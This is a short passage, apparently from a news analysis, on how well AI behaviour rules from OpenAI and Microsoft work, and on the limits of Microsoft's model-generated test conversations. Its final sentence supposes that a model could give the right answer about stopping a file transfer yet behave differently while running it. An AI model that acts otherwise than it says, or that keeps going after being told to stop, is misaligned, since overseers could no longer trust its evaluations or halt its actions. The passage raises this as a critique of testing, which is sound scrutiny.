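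It is too early to judge how well these rules work. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the revised Spec. Microsoft has not yet trained any models on its draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Its tests cover 15 basic behaviours, but the published examples are conversations generated by one of its own models. A model that gives the right answer in a conversation about stopping a file transfer might behave differently when it is running the transfer.
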